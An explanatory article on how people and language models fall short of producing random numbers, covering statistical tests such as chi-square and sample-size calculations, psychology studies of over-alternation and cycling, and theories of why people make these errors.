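# Human and language-model biases in generating random-looking numbers

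## What do random numbers look like, and how is a departure tested?

People and language models are both poor sources of random numbers. People inventing a random sequence repeat values too seldom, switch between them too often and favor a few digits. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also strongly favor certain numbers when a user asks for a random one. *Making Heads and Tails of Generation Loss* (Renelle, Budgett and Chernoff, 2022) traces research on people's repetition avoidance (giving the same value twice in a row less often than chance would) back to experiments in 1920.

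Numbers that a person makes up to fabricate measurements can differ from recorded ones in ways that a statistician can count. AI systems can make fabrication harder to detect, because a system that can run code can also run a pseudo-random generator, a fixed procedure whose output passes tests of randomness. In either case, the numbers are compared with what chance would produce.

### What chance produces

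Suppose someone is asked to write down 100 random digits from 0 to 9. If the digits were drawn fairly, each would appear about 10 times. The list has 99 neighboring pairs, and the second digit of a pair matches the first one time in ten, so about 10 pairs would be immediate repeats such as 44. On average, the same digit would appear three times in a row about once.

In a typical list of 100 random digits, the most common digit appears around 15 times and the rarest around 5. A list with exactly 10 of each digit occurs by chance only about once in 42 million tries, and a list in which no digit is immediately repeated occurs about once in 34,000.

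Random sequences contain more long runs than most people expect. Two hundred tosses of a fair coin produce about 100 runs (unbroken stretches of heads or of tails), because each toss has an even chance of ending the run before it. About 50 of these runs reach length two, 25 reach length three, and the number keeps halving, to about 3 that reach length six. At least one run of six or more appears in about 96.5 percent of such sequences, so a sequence without one is unusual.

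Schilling's *Long Run Predictions* (1994) makes the same halving argument and gives a rule of thumb that follows from it: the longest run of heads or tails in $n$ tosses is about $\log_2 n$. For 200 tosses that is between seven and eight, and doubling the number of tosses adds only one. Schilling applies a version of the rule to a famous run of 26 blacks on a roulette wheel at Monte Carlo in 1913. If honest wheels have been spun half a billion times in history, which is a rough guess, the longest run of one color should be about 27.

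Teachers use this in a classroom exercise that Renelle and colleagues credit to Varga in 1963. Half the students each toss a coin 200 times and write down the results, while the other half each invent a sequence of the same length. The teacher then labels the sequences with a run longer than five as real, and is usually right. Hill (1999), in *The Difficulty of Faking Data*, describes setting the same task as homework and separating nearly all the true lists from the faked ones at a glance.

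Varga's rule is a statistical test. It misclassifies about 3.5 percent of lists of real coin flips as invented because they contain no run of six, and this figure can be calculated from the probabilities of coin flips alone. The share of invented lists that pass as real depends on who invents them. A pupil who knows the rule can beat it by including a run of six.

### Uniform and independent

Ideal random digits are *uniform*, meaning that every possible value is equally likely, and *independent*, meaning that knowing the earlier values does not help to predict the next one. Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010), in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, a manual from the US standards agency NIST, take the fair coin as their ideal because each side has a probability of exactly one half and no toss affects a later one.

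Either property can hold without the other. The sequence 0123456789 repeated ten times is perfectly uniform, with exactly ten of each digit, but anyone who has seen the first twenty digits can predict the rest. Rolls of a ten-sided die with a 7 on two faces and a 3 on none are independent, because no roll affects the next, but they are not uniform.

Human and machine biases can be failures of uniformity or of independence. A favored number, which a person or model gives far more often than its fair share, is a failure of uniformity. Repetition avoidance and over-alternation, which is switching between two outcomes more often than expected by chance, are failures of independence. With only two outcomes, these are the same bias, since not repeating heads means switching to tails. A tester who counts only how often each digit appears can therefore miss a fault in the order of the digits. The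 standard of ten equally likely digits also fits the last digits of many real measurements, so the same tests are useful on data that someone may have made up.

### Counting digits

The usual test for uniformity is the chi-square test, which adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{d=0}^{9} \frac{(O_d - E_d)^2}{E_d}$$

Here $O_d$ is the number of times that digit $d$ occurs in the list, and $E_d$ is the number expected, which for uniform digits is a tenth of the list's length. Suppose that someone's 100 digits have these counts:

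| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 9 | 17 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap from 10 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −2 | +1 | −3 | −1 | +7 | +5 | −2 |
| Squared gap ÷ 10 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The bottom row adds up to a chi-square of 11.0, which a tester compares with the values fair digits would give. Those values depend on the degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can vary freely. There are nine here, because nine of the counts and the total fix the tenth. With nine degrees of freedom, the chi-square for fair digits averages 9 and exceeds 16.92 only 5 percent of the time. A tester who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm therefore rejects uniformity only when the chi-square is above 16.92.

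A statistic of 11.0 is unremarkable, since fair digits reach or exceed it more than a quarter of the time. The 17 sevens and 15 eights look suspicious, but a list of 100 digits is too short to distinguish them from chance. If a list of 200 had the same proportions, the gap between each digit's count and its expected count would double, and the statistic would rise to 22.0, which fair digits reach or exceed less than 1 percent of the time.

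The 16.92 comes from a smooth curve that approximates the behavior of the counts, and the approximation fails when the expected counts are small. Penn State's *Lesson 16*, part of an online statistics course, gives the rule of thumb that each expected count should be at least five, which requires at least 50 numbers when testing digits and 500 when testing whole numbers from 1 to 100.

When the rule fails, or when the numbers are not independent even in a fair draw, a tester can simulate fair draws and compare them with the real data. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) did this for lottery tickets of six different numbers from 1 to 49. It scored each source by how many numbers it effectively used, from 6 (the same ticket every time) to 49 (all numbers equally often). It then generated 20,000 sets of fair tickets, each as large as the real set, and counted how many scored as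 low as the real set or lower. With a tiny adjustment, that share is the probability that a fair source would look at least that concentrated.

### How many numbers a tester needs

Whether a test will catch a bias depends on the size of the bias and the length of the list, and a tester can work out the trade-off in advance. Imagine a source that gives 7 and 8 each 15 percent of the time and every other digit 8.75 percent. Putting these probabilities in place of the counts gives the expected signal per number:

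$$2 \times \frac{(0.15-0.10)^2}{0.10} + 8 \times \frac{(0.0875-0.10)^2}{0.10} = 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.0625$$

Multiplying this by the length of the list gives roughly how much the bias raises the average chi-square above its usual 9. For 100 digits the increase is 6.25, so the average is about 15, still below the cutoff of 16.92. The test would detect the bias about one time in three.

According to Real Statistics, a website on statistical methods, the full calculation uses a shifted form of the chi-square curve, where the shift equals this product of signal and sample size. With nine degrees of freedom, the shift must be about 15.6 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a departure at the 5 percent level. Dividing 15.6 by the signal, 0.0625, shows that the test needs about 250 numbers.

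Repeats need a separate calculation. Suppose that a source repeats the previous digit 6 percent of the time instead of 10. Neighboring pairs overlap, but for fair digits a repeat in one place is independent of a repeat in any other, so a tester can treat the pairs like tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in ten. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the number of trials needed to tell a proportion $p_1$ from a standard $p_0$:

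$$N \ge \left( \frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{|p_1-p_0|} \right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80 percent. With $p_0 = 0.10$ and $p_1 = 0.06$, the numerator is 0.588 + 0.200 and the denominator is 0.04, so the ratio is 19.7 and its square is about 388. A tester therefore needs roughly 390 neighboring pairs, and a correction that NIST also gives would add another 25. In a list of 100 digits, six repeats would be weak evidence of a departure from randomness, because about one random list in eight has six or fewer.

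Both biases are illustrations with round numbers, not estimates of how people or models behave. They show that a moderate bias can easily go unnoticed in the first hundred numbers, even if it would be obvious in a thousand.

A test needs fewer numbers if the tester already suspects particular digits. A tester who suspected 7 and 8 before seeing any data could check only whether those two make up 30 percent of the list instead of 20. By the same NIST formula, that takes about 137 numbers, a little over half of what the general test needs. The tester has to choose the pair before looking at the data, because some pair of digits will be the most common in any list, and a tester who picks the pair afterward will find "biases" in fair data.

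### The limits of any test

The sample sizes above are for particular tests, and a better test might need fewer samples. How many fewer depends on the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same value. For digits, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in each digit's probability. The source that favors 7 and 8 has a distance of 0.1 from uniform. The event with the largest difference is "the digit is 7 or 8", which has a probability of 30 percent for the biased source and 20 percent for a fair one.

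CMU's *Lecture Notes 27*, from a graduate statistics course, explains the distance with a guessing game. A coin toss decides which of two sources supplies a single observation, and the player has to name the source. Le Cam's lemma gives the lowest error rate any strategy can achieve, which is half of 1 minus the distance. Equivalently, the best test's false alarm rate and miss rate sum to 1 minus the distance. In the example, the best strategy with one digit is to call the source biased if the digit is 7 or 8. That is wrong for 20 percent of fair digits and 70 percent of biased ones. The two rates sum to 90 percent, so the player is wrong 45 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

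More observations help because the tester can compare whole lists, and lists from different sources lie further apart than single digits do. A formula in the CMU notes implies that the distance for lists of 250 digits from these two sources is at least 0.81, so the best test's two error rates sum to less than 0.19. The chi-square test's error rates at that length are 0.05 and 0.20, which sum to 0.25. It does slightly worse because it is designed to detect any imbalance, while the best test is designed to detect only this one. If the distance is zero, no test can separate the sources, however much data there is. For example, no statistical test could detect fabricated values drawn from exactly the distribution that real values follow.

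A sequence that passes a test may still be non-random in ways the test doesn't measure. For example, 0123456789 repeated ten times gets a perfect chi-square of 0 because each digit appears equally often. A careful tester would also be suspicious of that score, since chance rarely produces such an even result. Rukhin and colleagues point out that no finite set of tests is complete, because there are infinitely many patterns to test for. Their own suite has 15 tests, and Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, objects that even the weakest pseudo-random generators pass them easily. That objection concerns cryptography, where an adversary may try to predict the next number, but it also applies to fabricated data, since someone who knows which tests are likely to be used could make up numbers that pass them.

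A failed test also needs careful interpretation. A properly working random number generator that goes through 15 independent tests, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, will fail at least one about 14 percent of the time. The meaning of a failure also depends on how common the fault is. Hill gives the example of a drug test that is right 98 percent of the time, in a population where 1 percent of people use drugs. A person who tests positive is still about twice as likely to be a non-user, because there are so many non-users that their false alarms outnumber the true detections. Similarly, if fabricated data sets are rare, one that fails a test of its digits is still more likely to be genuine than fabricated.

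### How a language model produces a number

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a group of digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token it knows, a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Because this draw is random, any bias lies in the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how concentrated they are. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) describes how the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them. If 7 is four times as probable as 3 at a temperature of 1, it is sixteen times as probable at 0.5 and twice as probable at 2. A higher temperature flattens the preference but leaves the order of the options unchanged. The probabilities come from training. A base model has learned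 only to predict text, mostly text that people wrote. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give preferred answers, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use. This second stage matters for random numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the tuned version was less uniform in all 15 usable pairs.

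A model's answers vary from one run to the next because of the random draw, and *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* warns that a user can easily mistake this variation for randomness. Answers to the same request in separate conversations are independent, since the conversations share no memory, but they can be very far from uniform. When *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked a model 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 10, 97 percent of the answers were 7. The total variation distance between those answers and a uniform draw is 0.87, against 0.1 for the imaginary source that favors 7 and 8. A tester could usually tell the model from a fair draw by a single number. Attributing every 7 to the model and every other number to a fair draw would be wrong for 10 percent of fair draws and 3 percent of the model's answers.

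## What mistakes do people make when they try to be random?

You can recognize a model that answers 7 almost every time from a single number, but people are harder to recognize because their biases are milder and vary from person to person. Psychologists measure these biases by asking volunteers to imitate a fair coin or draw digits from an imaginary hat, then comparing the results with what chance would produce.

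### Invented coin tosses

The best-documented error with coins is over-alternation. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, measure it by the share of neighboring pairs in which the outcome changes. A sequence of $n$ tosses with $r$ runs has $n-1$ neighboring pairs and $r-1$ changes, so its alternation rate is

$$P(A) = \frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

The sequence HHTHTTHT switches between heads and tails in five of its seven adjacent pairs, a rate of 71 percent. A fair coin averages 50 percent. Falk and Konold tabulate eight results from studies in which people invented two-outcome sequences, and the average rates were all higher than a fair coin's, between 56 and 61 percent. Sequence length made little difference, as people switched 61 percent of the time in sequences of 10 and 59 percent in sequences of 300.

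A later and much larger experiment found a weaker bias. In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) asked online workers to invent strings of eight coin tosses. Most workers were asked for 50 strings, with 30 seconds for each. Excluding people who gave the same string more than five times left 21,975 strings from 471 people, with an alternation rate of 52.7 percent. The pay rule may partly explain the weaker bias, since workers were told they would earn nothing if a program could confidently identify their tosses as human. Falk and Konold also mention studies in which more motivating instructions brought people closer to chance.

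Over-alternation shortens runs, but it alone can't explain why Varga's classroom exercise works so well. Someone who switched 60 percent of the time, whatever had come before, would still produce a run of six in about 71 percent of 200-toss lists. In some experiments, people become more likely to switch as a run grows. Kleinberg and colleagues reprint figures from a 1997 paper by Rapoport and Budescu, whose participants switched 62 percent of the time after two identical tosses and 70 percent after three. If the 70 percent held for longer runs too, only about 42 percent of 200-toss lists would have a run of six, compared with 96.5 percent of real ones.

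This shortage of long runs varies in strength. The online workers also produced too few, but after three identical tosses they switched only 52 percent of the time. Shteingart and Loewenstein (2016), in *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation*, analyzed much longer sequences, 1,000 tosses from each of 30 people, and found that after a long run people switched less often than chance. The teacher's six-run rule is therefore probably more reliable for a short class exercise than for someone who has been inventing tosses for an hour.

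People also balance heads and tails too evenly when they make up coin tosses. Ten fair tosses contain exactly five heads about 25 percent of the time. In Shteingart and Loewenstein's data, stretches of ten made-up tosses did so more often, and very lopsided stretches were too rare. Kleinberg and colleagues also found too few lopsided sequences among made-up sets of eight tosses.

People also tend to choose heads for the first toss. *Heads or tails?* (2014), a paper led by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, reanalyzed several existing data sets and found that about 80 percent of people start with heads. The paper attributes this to the phrase "heads or tails", which puts heads first. The New Republic's *The Science of Explaining Heads or Tails* describes the experiments that followed. In the first, 175 people predicted ten tosses, and 79 percent began with heads, whether or not they could win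 money for correct guesses. In another, with 248 people, 87 percent began with heads when the instructions told them to "enter H for Heads", but 69 percent began with tails when the instructions mentioned tails first. With an imaginary coin that had a purple side and an orange side, 80 to 92 percent began with the color they had heard first.

The bias toward starting with heads is smaller when people produce many short strings. Only 57 percent of the strings that Kleinberg and colleagues collected start with heads, perhaps because someone writing a fiftieth string has reason to start it differently. Even at 80 percent, a first toss of heads is weak evidence that a person invented the list, because it multiplies the odds by only 1.6, the ratio of 80 percent to 50.

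### Invented digits

With more than two possible values, avoiding repeats is no longer the same as alternating, and people have more ways to go wrong. The most detailed recent data come from Angelike and Musch (2024), in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*. They had 830 adults in an online panel each click 200 digits from 1 to 9 on a three-by-three keypad, one every 1.5 seconds in time with a metronome. The instructions explained randomness as drawing a number from a hat, putting it back and shuffling, and the 30 participants with the most random sequences won a €5 bonus.

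The classic mistake is to avoid repeating numbers. Angelike and Musch (2025) write in *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, a follow-up paper on the same data, that immediate repeats are often exceedingly rare in such experiments. They add that the bias persists whether people work fast or slowly, and whatever range of numbers they choose from.

People also avoid other recent digits besides the previous one. They tend to cycle, meaning that the longer they have gone without using a digit, the more likely they are to pick it next. It takes an average of 25.5 fair draws from nine digits for every digit to appear, but the 830 participants needed only 16.

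Cycling also makes the digit counts too even at first. People used the nine digits more equally than expected by chance over their first 20 choices, but not over all 200.

Counting up or down is a less reliable sign that a person chose the numbers. Earlier researchers, whose participants often spoke their numbers aloud, found more pairs of consecutive numbers, such as 7-6 or 4-5, than chance would produce. On the keypad, the share of such pairs barely distinguished people's sequences from random ones. Participants favored keys close to the one they had just clicked, but close keys don't always have consecutive numbers. For example, 5 is directly above 8.

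In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) found that people make the same errors when some values should come up more often than others, or when they have only just learned the distribution they are drawing from.

### How psychologists score a sequence

Most of the scores in use come from two collections, which Angelike and Musch describe and test. In 1994 Ginsburg and Karpiuk proposed ten measures, including the number of immediate repeats, the gap between two uses of the same digit, and the "coupon score", the average number of digits needed to complete a full set. They grouped the measures that rose and fell together from person to person and found three tendencies: cycling, producing stereotyped series such as counting, and avoiding repeats. In 1998 Towse and Neil dropped the measures that duplicated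 others and added new ones. One is the phi index, which measures whether a digit returns after a given number of places as often as expected. Another is the redundancy index, which is zero when a person uses all digits equally often and rises as the counts become more uneven.

Here is an invented list of 20 digits from 1 to 9 that makes the typical mistakes:

3 7 1 7 8 4 2 9 5 1 8 3 6 9 3 5 2 4 7 8

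It contains no immediate repeats. A digit returns after two places once (7 1 7) and after three places once (3 6 9 3). The first full set is complete at the thirteenth digit, when 6 finally appears. Three digits occur three times, five occur twice and one occurs once, which gives a chi-square of 1.6. The only neighboring numbers in a row are 7 and 8, which appear together twice. All of these can be compared with fair draws:

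| Measure | This list | Fair average | Fair lists at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate repeats | 0 | 2.1 | 11% |
| Matches one to three places apart | 2 | 6 | 4% |
| Digits needed for the first full set | 13 | 25.5 | 5% |
| Chi-square of the digit counts | 1.6 | 8 | 2% |
| Neighboring numbers in a row | 2 | 3.8 | about 25% |

The last column shows how many fair lists err in the same direction, with too few repeats, too short a set or too even a count. One fair list in nine also has no repeats, so their absence is weak evidence. The figures that reflect cycling are more telling, but a person who cycles will score oddly on several of them at once, so multiplying the percentages together would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

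Angelike and Musch tested which measures best distinguish real participants' lists from random ones. They mixed the 830 human lists with 830 lists of digits generated from atmospheric noise and had a simple statistical model classify each list using one measure at a time. They scored the model only on lists it had not been fitted to. Because half the lists were human, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

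On full lists of 200 digits, the phi index for digits three places apart was right 96 percent of the time, the median gap between uses of the same digit 94 percent, and the coupon score 92 percent. The redundancy index, which uses only digit counts, was right 44 percent of the time, no better than guessing, although it had been right 78 percent of the time on the first 20 digits.

Testing the median gap was still close to 90 percent accurate with only 20 digits. The median gap is 7 in the invented list above, compared with around 4 in fair lists of that length. So a short list can provide a fair amount of evidence if the tester uses the right measure. But that accuracy applies to an equal mix of human and random lists. If invented lists were rare, most alarms would be false, as with Hill's drug test.

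### A model of each person's habits

Scores describe a finished list. A model that predicts the next digit can separate the habits that produced it, and can do so for each person. Angelike and Musch's 2025 model gives every digit $i$ a weight based on what the person has already chosen, then converts the weights into probabilities:

$$w_i = e^{\epsilon r_i + \delta d_i + \beta \log_2 g_i}, \qquad P(i) = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + \dots + w_9}$$

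Here $r_i$ is 1 if choosing $i$ would repeat the last digit and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the distance on the keypad between $i$ and the last digit, and $g_i$ is how many places back the person last used $i$. The other three symbols, $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and $\beta$, describe the person's habits. A negative $\epsilon$ means avoiding repeats (the average was −0.41), a negative $\delta$ means preferring nearby keys (−0.32), and a positive $\beta$ means cycling through the digits (0.77).

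With these average values, the model predicts that the most likely digit to follow the invented list, which ends in 8, is 1. Its probability is 20 percent because it has gone unused the longest. The next most likely digits are 6 and 9, at about 18 or 19 percent each. Another 8 has a probability of only 2 percent, compared with 11 percent in a fair draw. Most of that shortfall comes from cycling. Even with $\epsilon$ set to zero, which removes the special aversion to repeats, the probability of another 8 is only 3 percent.

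The experiment's prediction rates also improved most when the model included cycling. An earlier model by Yousif and colleagues used only a tendency to repeat and a tendency to switch between low and high digits. It correctly predicted a person's next digit 14.1 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent by chance. Replacing the low-high switch with keypad distance raised this to 15.9 percent, and adding cycling raised it to 26.5 percent. Knowing that someone never repeats a digit can't help much, since it still leaves eight of the nine digits to choose from. The figures are slightly inflated because Angelike and Musch fitted each person's habits to the same 200 digits that the model then predicted.

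When Angelike and Musch used the model to simulate participants, a classifier could still tell the simulated lists from the real ones 72 percent of the time by checking how unevenly the lists used blocks of three digits. Real people repeat some favorite blocks more often than the three habits imply.

The model also shows how much people differ. Angelike and Musch assumed that the strength of each habit follows a bell curve across the population. Their estimated averages and spreads imply that about 98 percent of people cycle to some degree. But nearly 40 percent have a positive $\epsilon$, which means they lean slightly toward repeating once cycling is accounted for. About a third prefer distant keys to nearby ones.

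### Favored numbers

People's preferences for certain numbers show most clearly when each person gives only one answer, because they have no earlier answers to balance. In 1976, Kubovy and Psotka described how people asked to name a single digit choose 7 most often. A popular claim is that people choosing a number from 1 to 100 favor 37 and 73, along with other numbers that contain a 7.

The best-known support for that claim is an informal poll of about 200,000 people by the science video channel Veritasium. The respondents chose to take part, and followers of a science channel may be unusually likely to know which numbers have a reputation for seeming random. The large sample makes the ranking very precise for the people who answered, but it doesn't make them representative of anyone else.

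A smaller experiment produced a different ranking. For *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Nelson (2013) asked one group of people for a random number from 1 to 100 and another group for their favorite. The numbers 5, 67 and 69 tied as the most common "random" answers, while the favorites included 7, 13, 42 and 69. The statistics in the post imply about 567 participants. If the two groups were of similar size, a fair draw would give each number fewer than three picks on average, so the order at the top depends heavily on luck. The result doesn't support 37 and 73 as general favorites, but it is only weak evidence against them.

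In Nelson's comparison across the whole range of numbers, how often people gave a number as random correlated with how often others gave it as a favorite, at 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. People who try to choose at random thus partly draw on the numbers they like. They don't simply name a favorite, though, because the "random" numbers averaged 46.9 and the favorites 30.7. A fair draw would average 50.5.

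Like the first coin toss, a single answer is weak evidence of who or what produced it. If people chose 37 three times as often as expected by chance, seeing a 37 would only triple the odds that a person had picked it.

### How predictable people are

Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to find how predictable invented coin tosses are in principle. A forecaster sees the first seven tosses of a string and states a probability that the eighth is heads. The penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so always saying 50 percent gives a penalty of 0.25. For comparison, they built a lookup table that records how often people followed each of the 128 possible openings with heads. Because the table draws on nearly 22,000 strings, its forecasts come close to the best possible from the seven tosses alone.

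Its error was 0.2439, an improvement of 0.0061 over always forecasting one half. For well-calibrated forecasts, this improvement equals the average squared distance between the forecast and one half. The square root of 0.0061 is 0.078, so a typical forecast was about 58 to 42, and someone who always bet on the likelier side would win at most about 58 percent of the time.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested two existing models in which people expect heads and tails to even out, and the better one achieved only 13 percent of the possible improvement in prediction. People's habits are evidently more complex than a tendency to balance heads and tails.

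The lookup table was only slightly better at telling a person's string from a real one. Its error on that task was 0.2422, so by the same reasoning it could be right about a single string at most 59 percent of the time. The total variation distance between human and fair strings of eight tosses was at most about 0.18.

A chi-square test on all 21,975 strings together, however, decisively rejected a fair coin. By the NIST formula for sample sizes, a tester needs about 195 neighboring pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting someone who switches 60 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. At the online workers' rate of 52.7 percent, the same test needs about 2,700 pairs, or nearly 400 strings of eight. The errors are reliable across many people, but one person's short sequence of coin tosses is weak evidence of them.

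One reason these forecasts are weak is that they apply the same rule to everyone. Shteingart and Loewenstein predicted each toss from the ones before it, first with one set of habits for all 30 participants and then with a separate set for each. The shared version was wrong 46 percent of the time and the individual version 39 percent. The most recent toss clearly affected 20 of the 30 people when analyzed separately, but it had almost no effect on average because some tended to switch and others to repeat, and these effects largely canceled out. In an earlier study that Shteingart and Loewenstein cite, 71 percent of people switched too often, while a minority switched too rarely. The 30 participants agreed much more about the toss three places back, which they consistently avoided matching.

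Some of the differences are related to education and age. In the keypad experiment, people who had studied probability at school or gone on to higher education tended to produce more random lists, though still clearly less random than the atmospheric noise. *Human behavioral complexity peaks at age 25* based its finding on five short tasks, including a series of 12 imagined coin tosses. Angelike and Musch report that the decline after 25 becomes steeper around 60.

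Individual habits also persist. In *Random behavior is stable across tasks and time*, Boger, Yousif and colleagues compared the same people's behavior in different tasks and in separate sessions. How often a person repeated, how far they jumped and how often they changed direction were all correlated across tasks and sessions, at about 0.3 to 0.6. But these habits barely helped predict a person's specific choices. When the researchers used a person's habits from one session to predict number choices in a later one, the actual choice was among the model's top three 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.4 percent for a baseline that excluded that person's data.

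## Why do people make these mistakes, and can they unlearn them?

Habits that persist across tasks and sessions probably have lasting causes. People may have a wrong idea of what chance looks like, or they may lack the memory and self-control to produce the sequence they have in mind. They may also have drawn reasonable conclusions from the short random sequences they have seen.

### A wrong idea of chance

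In the early 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge a sequence by how well it represents the process behind it, a shortcut they called representativeness. A long series of coin tosses is about half heads and has no obvious pattern, so people expect the same of a short one. HTHTTH therefore seems more likely than HHHHHH, although each has a 1 in 64 chance with a fair coin. People who believe this will try to balance heads and tails every few tosses when they make up a sequence, so they switch between the two too often.

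The economist Matthew Rabin turned the idea into a model in which people treat tosses like balls drawn from a small urn and not put back. Suppose the urn starts with five heads and five tails. After one head, four heads and five tails remain, so the chance of a switch is 5/9, or 56 percent. It rises to 62.5 percent after two heads and 71 percent after three. Rapoport and Budescu's participants switched at close to these rates after two and three identical tosses, although an urn of another size would have fitted less well. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, review the competing explanations and prefer one based on Rabin's model. That explanation must be incomplete, because models of this kind captured little of what was predictable in Kleinberg and colleagues' strings.

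If a belief causes the bias, the bias should also appear when people judge sequences without having to produce or remember anything, and it does. Biesaga and Nowak (2024), in *The role of the working memory storage component*, cite experiments in which people rated sequences that switch 60 to 70 percent of the time as more random than those that switch 50 percent of the time. Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar's review *The perception of randomness* also reports that people expect short runs, but adds that people's limited abilities introduce further biases when they produce a sequence.

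### Memory and self-control

A person inventing digits has to keep track of recent answers, think of a new one and suppress answers that come too easily, such as the next number in a count. If these steps take time and attention, people should do worse when they hurry. Errors caused by a mistaken belief about chance should be the same at any speed.

*An architecturally constrained model of random number generation* (Sexton and Cooper, 2014) describes an experiment by Jahanshahi and colleagues in which people gave a digit every 3, 1.5 or 0.5 seconds. A counting score, which adds up the squared lengths of series such as 4-5-6, rose from 15 at the slowest pace to 28 at the middle pace and 49 at the fastest. In another experiment, magnetic stimulation of an area in the left front of the brain also made people count more, without clearly changing how evenly they used the digits or how strongly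 they cycled through them. A wrong idea of chance doesn't explain either result.

Sexton and Cooper built a computer model of how people generate random-looking digits. It picks a simple rule, such as "add three", and applies it to the last digit. It rejects the result if that digit is still in its memory of recent digits, differs from the last digit by one, or continues a series with equal steps. After a rejection, it picks another rule and tries again if time remains.

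Suppose the model has just produced 0, 2 and 5, and is using the rule "add three". The rule gives 8, which the model rejects because 2, 5, 8 has equal steps. Meanwhile, the 5 has partly activated its neighbor 6, as it might in a person used to counting, so 6 can become the next candidate before a new rule takes effect. The model would reject 6 too if it had enough time, but when it must respond quickly, it outputs 6.

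Sexton and Cooper set the model to match people at one speed, then changed only the time available. In one version, the counting score rose from 11 to 28 to 59, much as it did in people. At slow speeds the model also counts in twos more than in ones, as people do, because activation has often spread one number further by the time the model rejects the next number in the count.

The model fits other results less well. When people hurry, they use the possible pairs of digits less evenly, but the two versions of the model that included individual differences used them more evenly. Sexton and Cooper suggest that hurried people also fall back on well-practiced rules, which the model leaves out. The human data are also limited, because each experiment Sexton and Cooper tried to match had only 6 to 15 people.

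The model explains counting better than repetition avoidance, which Sexton and Cooper built in. The rule "repeat the last digit" has only a 1 percent chance of selection, and the check for recently used digits rejects most of the remaining repeats. In effect, these settings amount to a wrong idea of chance. It seems plausible that the two habits have different causes in people as well, and that repetition avoidance comes from a wrong idea of chance, since Angelike and Musch report that it persists at any pace.

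Poor memory matters in this task only because people try to make the whole sequence look random, and to do that they need to know what they have already said. A coin needs no memory to produce a random sequence. Biesaga and Nowak recount the psychologist Yaakov Kareev's argument that people would do best if they could remember either all of their earlier choices or none of them.

Biesaga and Nowak tested whether a memory aid helps people produce random sequences. They analyzed responses from 151 people who each imagined about 120 coin tosses at a fixed pace, 70 of whom could see their last seven tosses on the screen. They measured randomness by algorithmic complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that would print the sequence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the regular string 010101 scores 0.54 and 101001 scores 0.65.

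People who could see their previous tosses did not produce more complex sequences overall than people who could not. The complexity of their sequences fell more slowly at first, but both groups ended up at a similar level. Remembering recent tosses therefore seems to tire people but not to be the main cause of their errors.

The same participants also saw 64 pairs of seven-toss strings that differed only in the last toss, and picked the more random string in each pair. Their accuracy explained about 9 percent of the variation in the complexity of their own sequences. In a second study, with 142 people, performance on a memory test explained about 6 percent, even though everyone could see their recent tosses. Both links are modest and could partly reflect effort, since a participant who tries hard at one task probably tries hard at the other.

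### Learning from short stretches of chance

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren offered a more charitable explanation. Hahn and Warren (2009), in *Perceptions of randomness*, argue that some apparent errors reflect what people really see when they watch a limited number of tosses. Four tosses of a coin can come out in 16 equally likely ways, and two patterns of three tosses turn up in different numbers of them:

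| Pattern | Four-toss sequences containing it | Number of sequences | Total appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | HHHH, HHHT, THHH | 3 of 16 | 4 |
| HHT | HHTH, HHTT, HHHT, THHT | 4 of 16 | 4 |

The totals are equal because HHHH contains HHH twice, once in the first three tosses and once in the last three. HHT can't overlap with itself, so its appearances fall in more sequences. Someone who watches four tosses is therefore more likely to see HHT at least once, even though both patterns appear equally often on average.

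The gap is wider for longer patterns. In 20 tosses, HHHH appears at least once about 48 percent of the time, HTHT about 64 percent and HHHT about 75 percent, although each appears 1.06 times on average. A person who notices only whether a pattern has turned up would reasonably conclude that four heads in a row are rarer than three heads followed by a tail.

That conclusion doesn't help to predict the next toss. After three heads, another head and a tail are equally likely, so a person who switches more than half the time at that point is still not imitating a fair coin. Sun, Tweney and Wang criticized Hahn and Warren's treatment of the closely related gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads. Hahn and Warren (2010) replied in *Why three heads are a better bet than four*.

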